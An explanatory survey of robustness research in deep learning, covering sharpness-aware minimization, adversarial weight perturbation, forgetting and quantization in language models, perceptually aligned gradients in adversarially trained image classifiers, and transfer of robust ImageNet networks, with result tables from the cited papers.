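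On CIFAR-10, adversarial weight perturbation raised a wide network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04%. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.08% to 56.17%. When Wu and colleagues combined the method with five defences, clean accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points with three and fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points with the other two. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes the method's benefit mainly to reduced robust overfitting, and reports that large weight perturbations lower even the best robustness reached during training.

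Foret and colleagues do not cite this method. They describe as perhaps closest to their own work a concurrent paper by Xu Sun and colleagues, who corrupted weights both at random and adversarially to expose a network's vulnerabilities. SAM also has the form of adversarial training, but Foret and colleagues distinguish it from Sun's work because they derived it from research on generalization. The two lines of research have a common source in a 2017 paper led by Behnam Neyshabur, who later co-wrote the SAM paper. Wu and colleagues justified their method with a PAC-Bayes bound from that 2017 paper.

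### Gains on images

Foret and colleagues accounted for SAM's extra computation in their comparisons. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), they ran ordinary training for both the same number of epochs as SAM and twice as many, and reported the better result. On ImageNet, they trained each network for several lengths, so readers can compare runs that used the same amount of computation. The table gives test errors, averaged over five runs.

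| Network | Ordinary, 200 epochs | SAM, 100 epochs | Ordinary, 400 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.9% | 20.2% | 22.3% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 19.2% | 20.9% | 18.5% |

SAM was worse only in the shorter comparison on ResNet-50. In the longer one, the two larger networks overfitted under ordinary training, which makes SAM's advantage look larger. But even compared with the best result from ordinary training of any length, 200 epochs of SAM lowered the error by 0.9, 1.5 and 1.8 points on the three networks. This is much better evidence of a gain in clean accuracy than there is for AdvProp.

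But the baseline recipe was weak by later standards. After 400 epochs of SAM, which took as much compute as 800 ordinary epochs, ResNet-50 still had an error of 20.9%. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou's recipe later reached 19.6% without SAM.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) helped less when other regularizers had already improved the baseline. On CIFAR-100, SAM cut the error of PyramidNet, a deep convolutional network, from 19.7% to 14.6% with basic data augmentation. With AutoAugment and ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the network's layers, it cut the error only from 10.6% to 10.3%.

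SAM made networks far more robust to mistakes in their training labels. When Foret and colleagues randomly replaced 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 68.8% accuracy on correctly labelled test images and SAM reached 93.4%. Mixup reached 90.0%, and the best method designed for noisy labels reached 94.2%.

In further experiments, random weight changes helped less than adversarial ones of the same length, so the direction of the change matters. Taking five steps uphill instead of one left the test error on CIFAR-10 unchanged at 2.77%, although the extra steps reached a higher loss near the end of training. Training a model to resist large changes to images required a multi-step attack, but a weak adversary may be enough for SAM because nobody is going to attack the weights.

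### Vision transformers and language models

SAM had its largest effects on networks with few built-in assumptions about images. In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) trained such networks on ImageNet with only basic cropping and flipping, including the MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention.

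| Network | ImageNet accuracy | With SAM | Largest curvature | With SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.5% | 79.3% | 179.8 | 42.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 79.9% | 738.8 | 20.9 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4% | 77.4% | 1,644.4 | 22.5 |

The networks that gained most from SAM were those that had the sharpest minima and overfitted most under ordinary training. SAM raised the Mixer's training loss from 0.45 to 0.97 but improved its test accuracy by 11 points. Accuracy on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C also rose, from 46.6% to 56.5% for the vision transformer and from 33.8% to 48.8% for the Mixer.

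Chen and colleagues tuned the baselines' learning rate, weight decay and dropout before adding SAM, but they trained both versions for the same number of epochs, so SAM used about twice the computation. Longer training would probably not have closed such large gaps, because the networks were already overfitting, but better augmentation could have. Rebuffi and colleagues later reached 82.64% with nearly the same vision transformer and an ordinary training recipe. Chen and colleagues' result therefore shows that SAM can replace much of a strong training recipe, which is useful but less impressive than a five-point gain over the best available method.

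In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021) fine-tuned four smaller versions of T5 with and without SAM. They computed the uphill direction from only a quarter of each batch, which cut the slowdown in training from 100% to about 25%. In the Natural Questions test below, the model has to answer from memory.

| T5 version | SuperGLUE | With SAM | Natural Questions, exact match | With SAM |
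|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (77 million parameters) | 67.7 | 68.4 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| Base (250 million) | 75.3 | 78.5 | 18.1 | 20.6 |
| Large (800 million) | 84.3 | 84.6 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| XL (3 billion) | 87.2 | 89.1 | 27.5 | 28.8 |

The benefit often grew when training data were scarce, as it did with adversarial perturbations of embeddings. Bahri and colleagues ran each experiment only once. They also chose $\rho$ on SuperGLUE, which probably inflates the gains there a little. Some tasks are also tiny. SAM lowered the Large model's accuracy on CommitmentBank, a SuperGLUE task with 56 development examples, from 98.2% to 96.4%, a difference of one example. Extra computation is less likely to explain the overall gains, because the researchers kept each run's best checkpoint, and a baseline that had stopped improving would have gained little from another 25% of training.

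### The dispute over flatness

SAM often improves accuracy and reliably finds flatter minima, but that does not prove that the flatness causes the improvement. Foret and colleagues reported a result that fits their theorem poorly. The theorem concerns the single change to the weights that most increases the loss on the whole training set. In practice, they split each batch among several processors, and each computed the worst change for its own $m$ examples. When they varied $m$ on CIFAR-10, smaller values tended to give more accurate networks. Sharpness measured on smaller groups also better predicted the gap between training and test performance.

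In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion argued that the usual justifications for SAM, the PAC-Bayes bound and convergence to flat minima, are incomplete because they do not explain why SAM works better when each weight perturbation is computed on a small group of examples. If the bound were the reason SAM works, computing the perturbation on the whole training set should work best.

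The size of the group also affects which kind of sharpness SAM reduces. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) summarize an analysis of this effect by Kaiyue Wen, Tengyu Ma and Zhiyuan Li. They report that SAM reduces the largest curvature in any direction when it uses the full training set, and the sum of the curvatures in all directions when it uses one example at a time. The two can conflict, for example when one minimum has curvatures of 100 and 1 in its two directions and another has 60 in both. Full-batch SAM favors the second minimum, because its largest curvature is 60 instead of 100, while single-example SAM favors the first, because its curvatures sum to 101 instead of 120.

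Sharpness is also hard to define in a way that reflects what the network does. Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the same function can have a sharp or a flat minimum, depending on how its weights are scaled. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$ might have the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and identical predictions for every input, but the largest curvature, which is $w_1^2+w_2^2$ at such a minimum, is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Partly for this reason, Wu and colleagues limited weight changes relative to the size of each layer's weights, but standard SAM uses the same radius throughout.

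Later evidence has also weakened the correlation between flatness and generalization that motivated SAM. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested measures of sharpness that correct for scaling, on networks including vision transformers and fine-tuned language models. They found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalization, and that in several cases sharper networks did better on data unlike their training data. That same year, Wen, Li and Ma showed that in some simple networks, some of the flattest minima generalize badly, but SAM-like algorithms still find solutions that generalize well. This suggests that SAM has some other useful effect. In 2024, Jacob Springer, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Aditi Raghunathan argued that SAM holds back features a network has already learned well, which gives the network more opportunity to learn others.

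These papers make it risky to assume that any method for flattening a minimum will improve a network, though none of them disputes the measured gains in accuracy. Wu and colleagues had already found a counterexample in adversarial training. Of the methods they compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the highest robustness, because the network had not learned enough from its training data.

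### Forgetting and quantization in language models

Flatness has a more direct use when someone is going to change the weights after training. Developers fine-tune language models on new tasks, which can damage skills the models already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They also quantize models, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, to make them cheaper to run. If pretraining ends near a minimum and later work moves the weights by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by approximately

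$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

where $H$ is again a matrix of second derivatives, here those of the pretraining loss. A flatter minimum should therefore make the model forget less, whether or not it makes the model better to begin with.

Watts and colleagues tested this with more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. They trained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text, using either SAM or AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. They then fine-tuned the models on computer code, mathematics, instructions or music. SAM's pretraining loss was similar to AdamW's or worse. But when they took 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them to the same performance on code, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 for the AdamW model and only 0.1 for the SAM model.

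The advantage grew with the amount of pretraining, because AdamW models became more fragile the longer they trained, a problem that Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 and called catastrophic overtraining. SAM models still forgot less when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pretraining loss, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come only from SAM learning more slowly and so staying in the earlier, less fragile phase.

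Watts and colleagues then applied SAM to OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. They took a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The SAM version scored slightly lower on ten standard benchmarks, averaging 42.9 against 43.2. But after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics questions, it lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the AdamW version. It lost 22% less after fine-tuning on another mathematics dataset and 35% less after fine-tuning on instructions. The result for the fourth dataset, on music, is unclear, because Watts and colleagues claim an improvement on all four datasets when discussing their results but conclude that SAM did not reduce forgetting on this one.

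Storing the weights in 4 bits lowered the AdamW model's average by 4.3 points. The SAM model ended 2.6 points below the same starting score, a 40% smaller drop. However, most of the difference came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | AdamW | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, average | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
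| The other nine, average | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

GSM8K accounts for about 80% of the gap between the two quantized models. On the other nine benchmarks, the SAM model's drop in score is only about 17% smaller than the AdamW model's, again measured from the AdamW model's original scores. Watts and colleagues list a single random seed for the further training, so it is uncertain how often SAM would protect mathematical skill this well.

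The comparisons gave both optimizers the same number of tokens, but SAM uses twice as much computation per token. For OLMo-2-1B, SAM ran only on the last 50 billion of more than 4 trillion tokens, so it added only about 1% to the total computation. In the small models, where SAM ran throughout, the same computation would have let AdamW train on twice as many tokens. That would have improved the base model but, according to the researchers' results, also made it more fragile.

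A greater weakness is how the baseline was tuned. Watts and colleagues chose AdamW's learning rate to minimize pretraining loss, but they also found that a higher rate reduces forgetting without extra compute. Shortening the annealing period, the final phase in which the learning rate falls, has the same effect. With 60-million-parameter models, annealing for 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but forgetting was lowest at 5%, the shortest period they tried. An AdamW run tuned to limit forgetting might therefore match some of SAM's advantage, but they do not report comparing SAM with such a run.

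The measurements support the flatness explanation because the SAM models had lower curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the damage, especially after long pretraining with AdamW, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

Sidak Pal Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAM often performed worse than ordinary training on language modelling, even with twice the computation. They found that SAM reduced sharpness mainly by changing the scores from which the model computes its word probabilities, instead of making the underlying function smoother. Their modified version, Functional-SAM, avoids this problem. It outperformed AdamW at sizes up to about a billion parameters when both were trained for the same number of steps, though each step of Functional-SAM takes more computation.

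Researchers have also applied SAM to security. Developers sometimes train a language model to forget dangerous knowledge, but a little further fine-tuning can restore that knowledge. Chongyu Fan and colleagues (2025) treated such fine-tuning as an attack on the weights and used SAM during the forgetting stage, which made the knowledge harder to restore.

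## Perceptually aligned features in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training also changes which image patterns a network responds to. People can often recognize the new patterns, even when the network has lost accuracy.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made pictures of the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, in which the strongest points mark the pixels that most affect the loss. The pictures looked like noise for ordinary networks but followed the edges of the object for adversarially trained ones, with no processing beyond rescaling and clipping extreme values.

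They then ran PGD with a much larger budget than in training, about 32 instead of 4 on CIFAR-10. Attacks on an ordinary network produced noisy versions of the original picture, while attacks on a robust network often produced what looked like a picture of another class. Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez had seen similar effects on digits and letters when they penalized the size of the input gradient. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found recognizable images with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. The effect therefore does not depend on adversarial training.

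### Robust and non-robust features

Tsipras and colleagues used a toy problem to show how robust and ordinary networks can rely on different features. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One input equals $y$ with 95% probability and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ other inputs is $y$ times a small number $\eta$, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, each of these inputs is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

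An adversary who may move every input by 0.06 can shift that average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The 95% input barely changes, so a classifier that uses only this input has 95% accuracy with or without an attack. But any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and more data would not remove this conflict between clean accuracy and robustness.

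Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended the idea to real images. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal S}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

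A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust, like the 10,000 weak inputs in the toy problem. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not a person could see it. On this account, adversarial examples work by changing patterns that actually predict the label.

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to strip the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture, altered it until a robust network's last internal layer gave nearly the same values for both, and gave it the training picture's label. The unrelated picture had nothing to do with that label, so only the features the robust network used should have remained useful for predicting it. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way with an ordinary network. The attacks in the table are bounded in $\ell_2$ norm, with pixel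 values from 0 to 1.

| Training data and method | Clean accuracy | Attack, budget 0.25 | Attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust network's features, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary network's features, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

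The network trained ordinarily on the stripped pictures was fairly robust, though much less so than an adversarially trained one. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the ordinarily trained network's accuracy by at most 2%. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

The other experiment used only non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". When they chose the new classes at random, networks trained on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures from CIFAR-10 and 87.9% from Restricted ImageNet, which sorts animal pictures into nine broad groups.

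In a harder version, the pictures in each class were labeled as the next class on the list. A network that learned from the visible objects would get nearly every test picture wrong. Test accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet, far above chance. This is hard to explain unless the perturbations contain information about the classes that also holds for ordinary pictures.

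### Replies to the feature account

Preetum Nakkiran replied that some adversarial examples are also bugs. He constructed perturbations that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and training on them did not produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable.

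Gabriel Goh questioned whether the mislabelled pictures contained only non-robust features. He found that, with random labels, traces of robust features could account for a little of the test accuracy. This objection is weaker for the harder version of the experiment, where the robust features mostly point to the wrong class. Goh also showed that combining a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this, but replied that networks trained on such combinations would not have classified the test pictures correctly.

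Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks saw the results as one case of a wider problem, which is that networks rely on any pattern that predicts the label. They argued that robustness research should give more attention to other changes in the data, such as noise and blur.

More recently, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposed a competing explanation. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap. Small changes to many features can then add up to a large, false signal for another. Under this explanation, the perturbation need not contain real evidence of the new class. The success of training on mislabelled pictures still needs to be explained, and one possibility is that networks trained on similar data overlap their features in similar ways.

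The patterns are also sometimes meaningful to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did better than chance on most of the images.

### Inverting representations and visualizing features

If robust networks rely on patterns that people recognize, their internal features should be easier to inspect. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this on a network's representation $R(x)$, the list of values in its last layer before the output. They started from one picture, $x_1$, and searched for a change that would give it the representation of another, $x_2$:

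$$\min_{\delta}\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered picture had nearly the same representation as $x_2$ but still looked like $x_1$, whereas with a robust ResNet-50 it came to resemble $x_2$. The same happened with the robust network when the search started from noise, and when $x_2$ belonged to a class absent from the training data. The picture had to change by far more than the training budget before the robust network's representation of it came close to that of $x_2$, so training against small changes also affected the network's behaviour on much larger ones.

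The same approach can show what a single feature responds to. Engstrom and colleagues changed a picture to make one entry of $R$ as large as possible. In an ordinary network, this usually produced abstract patterns or barely changed how the picture looked. In a robust network, it produced recognizable features such as stripes or red limbs, and the same entry produced the same kind of feature from different starting pictures.

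Earlier researchers had obtained clearer visualizations from ordinary networks by adding constraints, for example by shifting and rotating the picture during the search. But a constraint may make the result look natural regardless of what the network has learned. Engstrom and colleagues used no such constraints, so their pictures are better evidence about the network itself.

The robust network's features were clearer, but it was less accurate on clean images. Its accuracy was 92.39% on Restricted ImageNet, compared with 98.01% for the ordinary network, and 57.90% on the full ImageNet, compared with 76.13%.

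### Generating and repairing images

A network whose gradients point towards recognizable objects can also create pictures. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used one robust ResNet-50 per dataset for several tasks that normally required specialized systems. To generate a picture of a class, they started from a random image with roughly the class's typical colours and layout, then took 60 PGD steps to raise the class's probability. To fill in a missing patch, they raised the probability of the correct class and penalized changes outside the patch. They also turned horses into zebras and sketches into realistic pictures. One classifier trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget failed at the horse task because it apparently associated horses with blue sky.

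Researchers at the time often compared image generators by Inception Score, which is high when a standard classifier is confident about each picture and the set covers many classes. On ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues' method scored 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, then the leading generator, and 331.9 for real pictures. On CIFAR-10, it scored 7.5, against 9.22 for BigGAN. As the researchers point out, the ImageNet result is misleading, because their method makes pictures by attacking a classifier, and such pictures tend to raise the confidence of other classifiers too.

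Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Here the robust classifier scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Later generators have scored much lower. William Peebles and Saining Xie's diffusion transformer reached 2.27 in 2022, and Boyang Zheng and colleagues reported 1.13 in 2025. Image sizes differ slightly between these tests, but that cannot account for the gap.

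The robust classifier enlarged images only slightly more accurately than bicubic interpolation, a simple formula that averages nearby pixels. On Restricted ImageNet pictures shrunk to an eighth of their width and height, it achieved a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 decibels, against 21.30 for bicubic interpolation, or about 5% less squared error. Its results did look sharper, and Santurkar and colleagues had deliberately avoided tuning. Their ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, so a classifier evidently doesn't need to be very accurate to generate images of a class. *MAGIC* (2022) used a classifier trained with a small perturbation budget, which kept high accuracy and could still synthesize images.

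Robust classifiers proved more useful for guiding other generators. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many steps, and a classifier's gradient can steer each step towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaced the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one that also accounts for how far the process has gone, and reported better images. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) applies the idea to flow models, a related type of generator. But a better classifier does not help most large image generators, because they now use classifier-free guidance, which replaces the classifier with a comparison of the generator's own outputs with and without the class or caption.

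### Why robust gradients align

Ordinary training determines a classifier's outputs on real pictures but does little to constrain its gradients. Suppose pictures have two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is always zero in real pictures. The classifiers $x_1+10x_2$ and $x_1+0.1x_2$ then give identical scores to every real picture. But the first classifier's gradient lies almost entirely along $x_2$, which never varies in real pictures. For a picture with $x_1=1$, lowering $x_2$ from 0 to −0.2 changes the first classifier's score from 1 to −1, but the second classifier's score only from 1 to 0.98.

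The real pictures in this example form a line, or more generally a manifold, within the plane of possible pictures. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, call a model off-manifold robust if changes that leave the manifold affect its output less than changes along it. They prove that, for very small random noise, this is equivalent to the model's gradient lying mostly along the manifold. In the example, the off-manifold component accounts for 99% of the squared length of the first classifier's gradient and 1% of the second's.

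Adversarial training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, but a classifier must stay sensitive to differences between real images to label them correctly. It has no such need in directions off the image manifold, so the penalty can reduce sensitivity there without hurting accuracy. This is one reason the remaining sensitivity lies mainly along the manifold. Too strong a penalty would also suppress sensitivity to the useful differences. Srinivas and colleagues therefore distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect alignment and accuracy differently.

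Even gradients along the manifold might highlight the background, so Srinivas and colleagues separate the parts of a picture that carry information about the label (the signal) from the rest. If cats and dogs appear against the same mix of backgrounds, only the animal is signal. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one with perfect knowledge of the data, lie on the signal manifold. Earlier researchers had mostly judged alignment by eye, but Srinivas and colleagues measured how closely a classifier's gradients resembled those of a generative model. This similarity correlated well with off-manifold robustness.

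Srinivas and colleagues' account is hard to reconcile fully with that of Ilyas and colleagues. It assumes that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie on the signal manifold. But if imperceptible patterns predict the label, they are signal too, and an ideal classifier would use them. The mislabelled pictures suggest that at least some of the "noise" in ordinary gradients consists of such patterns. Both accounts may be partly right. Adversarial training may remove some directions that carry no information, which need not reduce accuracy, and others that carry information people cannot see, which would.

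Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the link in the opposite direction. They trained classifiers on ordinary pictures only, with an added penalty on their gradients:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g(x,c)\big)\Big)$$

Here $f_c$ is the network's score for class $c$, and $g(x,c)$ is a direction that should make the picture look more like that class. The penalty is zero when the two directions coincide, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For $g$, they tried gradients from a diffusion model and simpler choices, such as the direction from the picture to the average picture of the class.

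The resulting classifiers were much more robust than ordinary ones. They were comparable to adversarially trained classifiers, and did better when data were scarce. Adding the penalty to existing adversarial training methods improved robustness by up to 5.25%. This is good evidence that alignment can produce robustness, but it doesn't show that alignment implies robustness. The experiments cover only certain ways of aligning gradients, and a classifier could have recognizable gradients on most pictures and still be vulnerable on other inputs.

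### Comparison with human perception

Recognizable examples do not show that a network perceives pictures as people do, but metamers allow a stricter test. Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but that a given system processes as the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated pictures and sounds that matched a natural example at a chosen layer of a network. Engstrom and colleagues had performed essentially the same inversion, but Feather and colleagues asked people to identify the results.

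Metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks were often completely unrecognizable to people. Adversarial training made them easier to recognize, but people still did worse on them than on natural stimuli. A network's resistance to attack did not fully predict how recognizable its metamers were. Metamers that people could not recognize were often unrecognizable to other networks too, which suggests that each network ignores some differences for reasons specific to that network.

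*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies a similar mismatch for whole classes. It considers all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and relates the dimension of this set to robustness. A few extra dimensions make the set much larger. If each dimension allowed ten distinguishable settings, a set with 30 dimensions would contain ten billion times as many images as one with 20, and a person might think almost none of the extra images belonged to the class. The fixed threshold complicates comparisons between networks. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 pictures that they classify correctly, so the set would exclude many real examples.

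Other experiments show that robust networks capture aspects of human vision. In 2023, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo used them to compute small changes to pictures that strongly altered which object people reported seeing. Changes of the same size computed with ordinary networks had little effect. Morgan Talbot and colleagues (2025) used robust networks to make training pictures easier to recognize, and to choose pictures of suitable difficulty for people learning to classify skin lesions, tissue samples and other images. The learners' later accuracy on unaltered pictures was 33% to 72% higher than that of a control group. To compare networks with people, *MAME* adjusts pictures in response to a person's answers to find differences that the person cannot detect.

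### Gains in capability and interpretability

The clearest capability gain is in judging whether pictures look alike, which is useful for image search and for evaluating image generators. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Each version chose which of two pictures was more similar to a third, and was scored on its agreement with people on unaltered pictures. One form of adversarial fine-tuning used labelled pictures, while the other used no labels and trained the model only to keep its outputs stable under attack.

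| Image network | Ordinary CLIP | Robust, without labels | Robust, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.1% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 87.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% |

The robust versions received extra training, so this comparison is not compute-matched. But the version without labels learned nothing new about which objects the pictures showed, which makes it more plausible that robustness itself helped. The gain is still in only one skill, defined by agreement with people. The networks with the most recognizable features lost classification accuracy, though their features may transfer better to new tasks.

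Image generation with robust classifiers added little lasting capability, and the other results mainly help researchers understand networks and human vision. The benefit for interpretability is also limited, because a clear picture of a robust network's features may reveal little about an ordinary network. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) looks for realistic changes to a picture that would alter a classifier's decision. It uses a separate robust network to determine which changes count as natural, which steers the search away from non-robust features. The explanations should be easier for people to follow, but they may leave out part of the reason for the decision if the classifier itself relies on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues warned of this in 2019, arguing that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model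 depends on such features, and that the remedy is to change how the model is trained.

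## Transfer of adversarially trained networks to new tasks

Adversarially trained networks usually lose accuracy on the dataset they learned from, but they may be better starting points for other tasks, perhaps because their features are closer to the ones people use. Two research groups tested this on ImageNet networks in July 2020, and both found that adversarial training helped.

### Fixed-feature and full-network transfer

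Researchers commonly reuse an ImageNet network in one of two ways. Fixed-feature transfer replaces the last layer with a new linear layer and trains only that layer. A ResNet-50 passes 2,048 values to it, so a task with ten classes needs only about 20,000 new weights, and the other 23.5 million stay fixed. Full-network transfer starts from the old weights and retrains all of them. It takes more computation and usually gives higher accuracy, but fixed-feature transfer tests the original features more directly because training cannot change them.

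In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and versions of ResNet-50 two and four times as wide. They trained each network both ordinarily and adversarially, using nine $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.01 to 5 for the adversarial training. A budget of 3, spread evenly over a picture, changes each pixel value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then transferred the networks to 12 datasets, using only ordinary pictures for the new training and the tests. The table gives the average accuracy over ten trials, with the best architecture and budget for each dataset.

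| Dataset | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, robust | Full network, ordinary | Full network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |
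| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |

The two CIFAR datasets accounted for more than half of the total fixed-feature gain. The average gain on the other ten was 2.7 points. Retraining the whole network removed most of the advantage, leaving an average gain of 0.75 points over all 12 datasets. The ordinary network did slightly better on Flowers and Pets.

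Both kinds of network trained for 90 epochs, but adversarial training used about four times as much computation because the attack took three steps per image. The extra computation is needed only once, however, and everyone who reuses the network can benefit from it.

Salman and colleagues also used ResNet-50s as starting points for object detection (drawing a box around each object) and instance segmentation (outlining each object pixel by pixel). The best of several robust networks beat their one ordinary network at detection on the PASCAL VOC and COCO datasets and at segmentation on COCO, but choosing the best of several favours the robust side. They also did not tune the detection software, whose default settings suited a slightly different ResNet-50. With that version, ordinary training scored 0.07 points higher than the best robust network on COCO detection, while the robust networks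 stayed ahead on the other two tests.

### Accuracy and robustness as opposing effects

In 2019, Simon Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally transfer better. Robust networks seem to break this rule. Adversarial training with a budget of 3 lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 62.8% but made its fixed features much better for CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues proposed that ImageNet accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed. Adversarial training increases robustness but lowers accuracy, so the best budget is a compromise between the two.

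They tested the first part by holding the budget at 3 and varying the architecture. The CIFAR-10 results come from full-network transfer.

| Network | ImageNet, ordinary | CIFAR-10, ordinary | ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 77.37% | 97.84% | 66.12% | 98.67% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.32% | 97.47% | 65.92% | 98.22% |
| VGG16 | 73.66% | 96.08% | 56.78% | 97.27% |
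| MobileNet-v2 | 65.26% | 95.86% | 50.05% | 96.91% |
| ShuffleNet | 64.25% | 95.82% | 42.87% | 96.23% |
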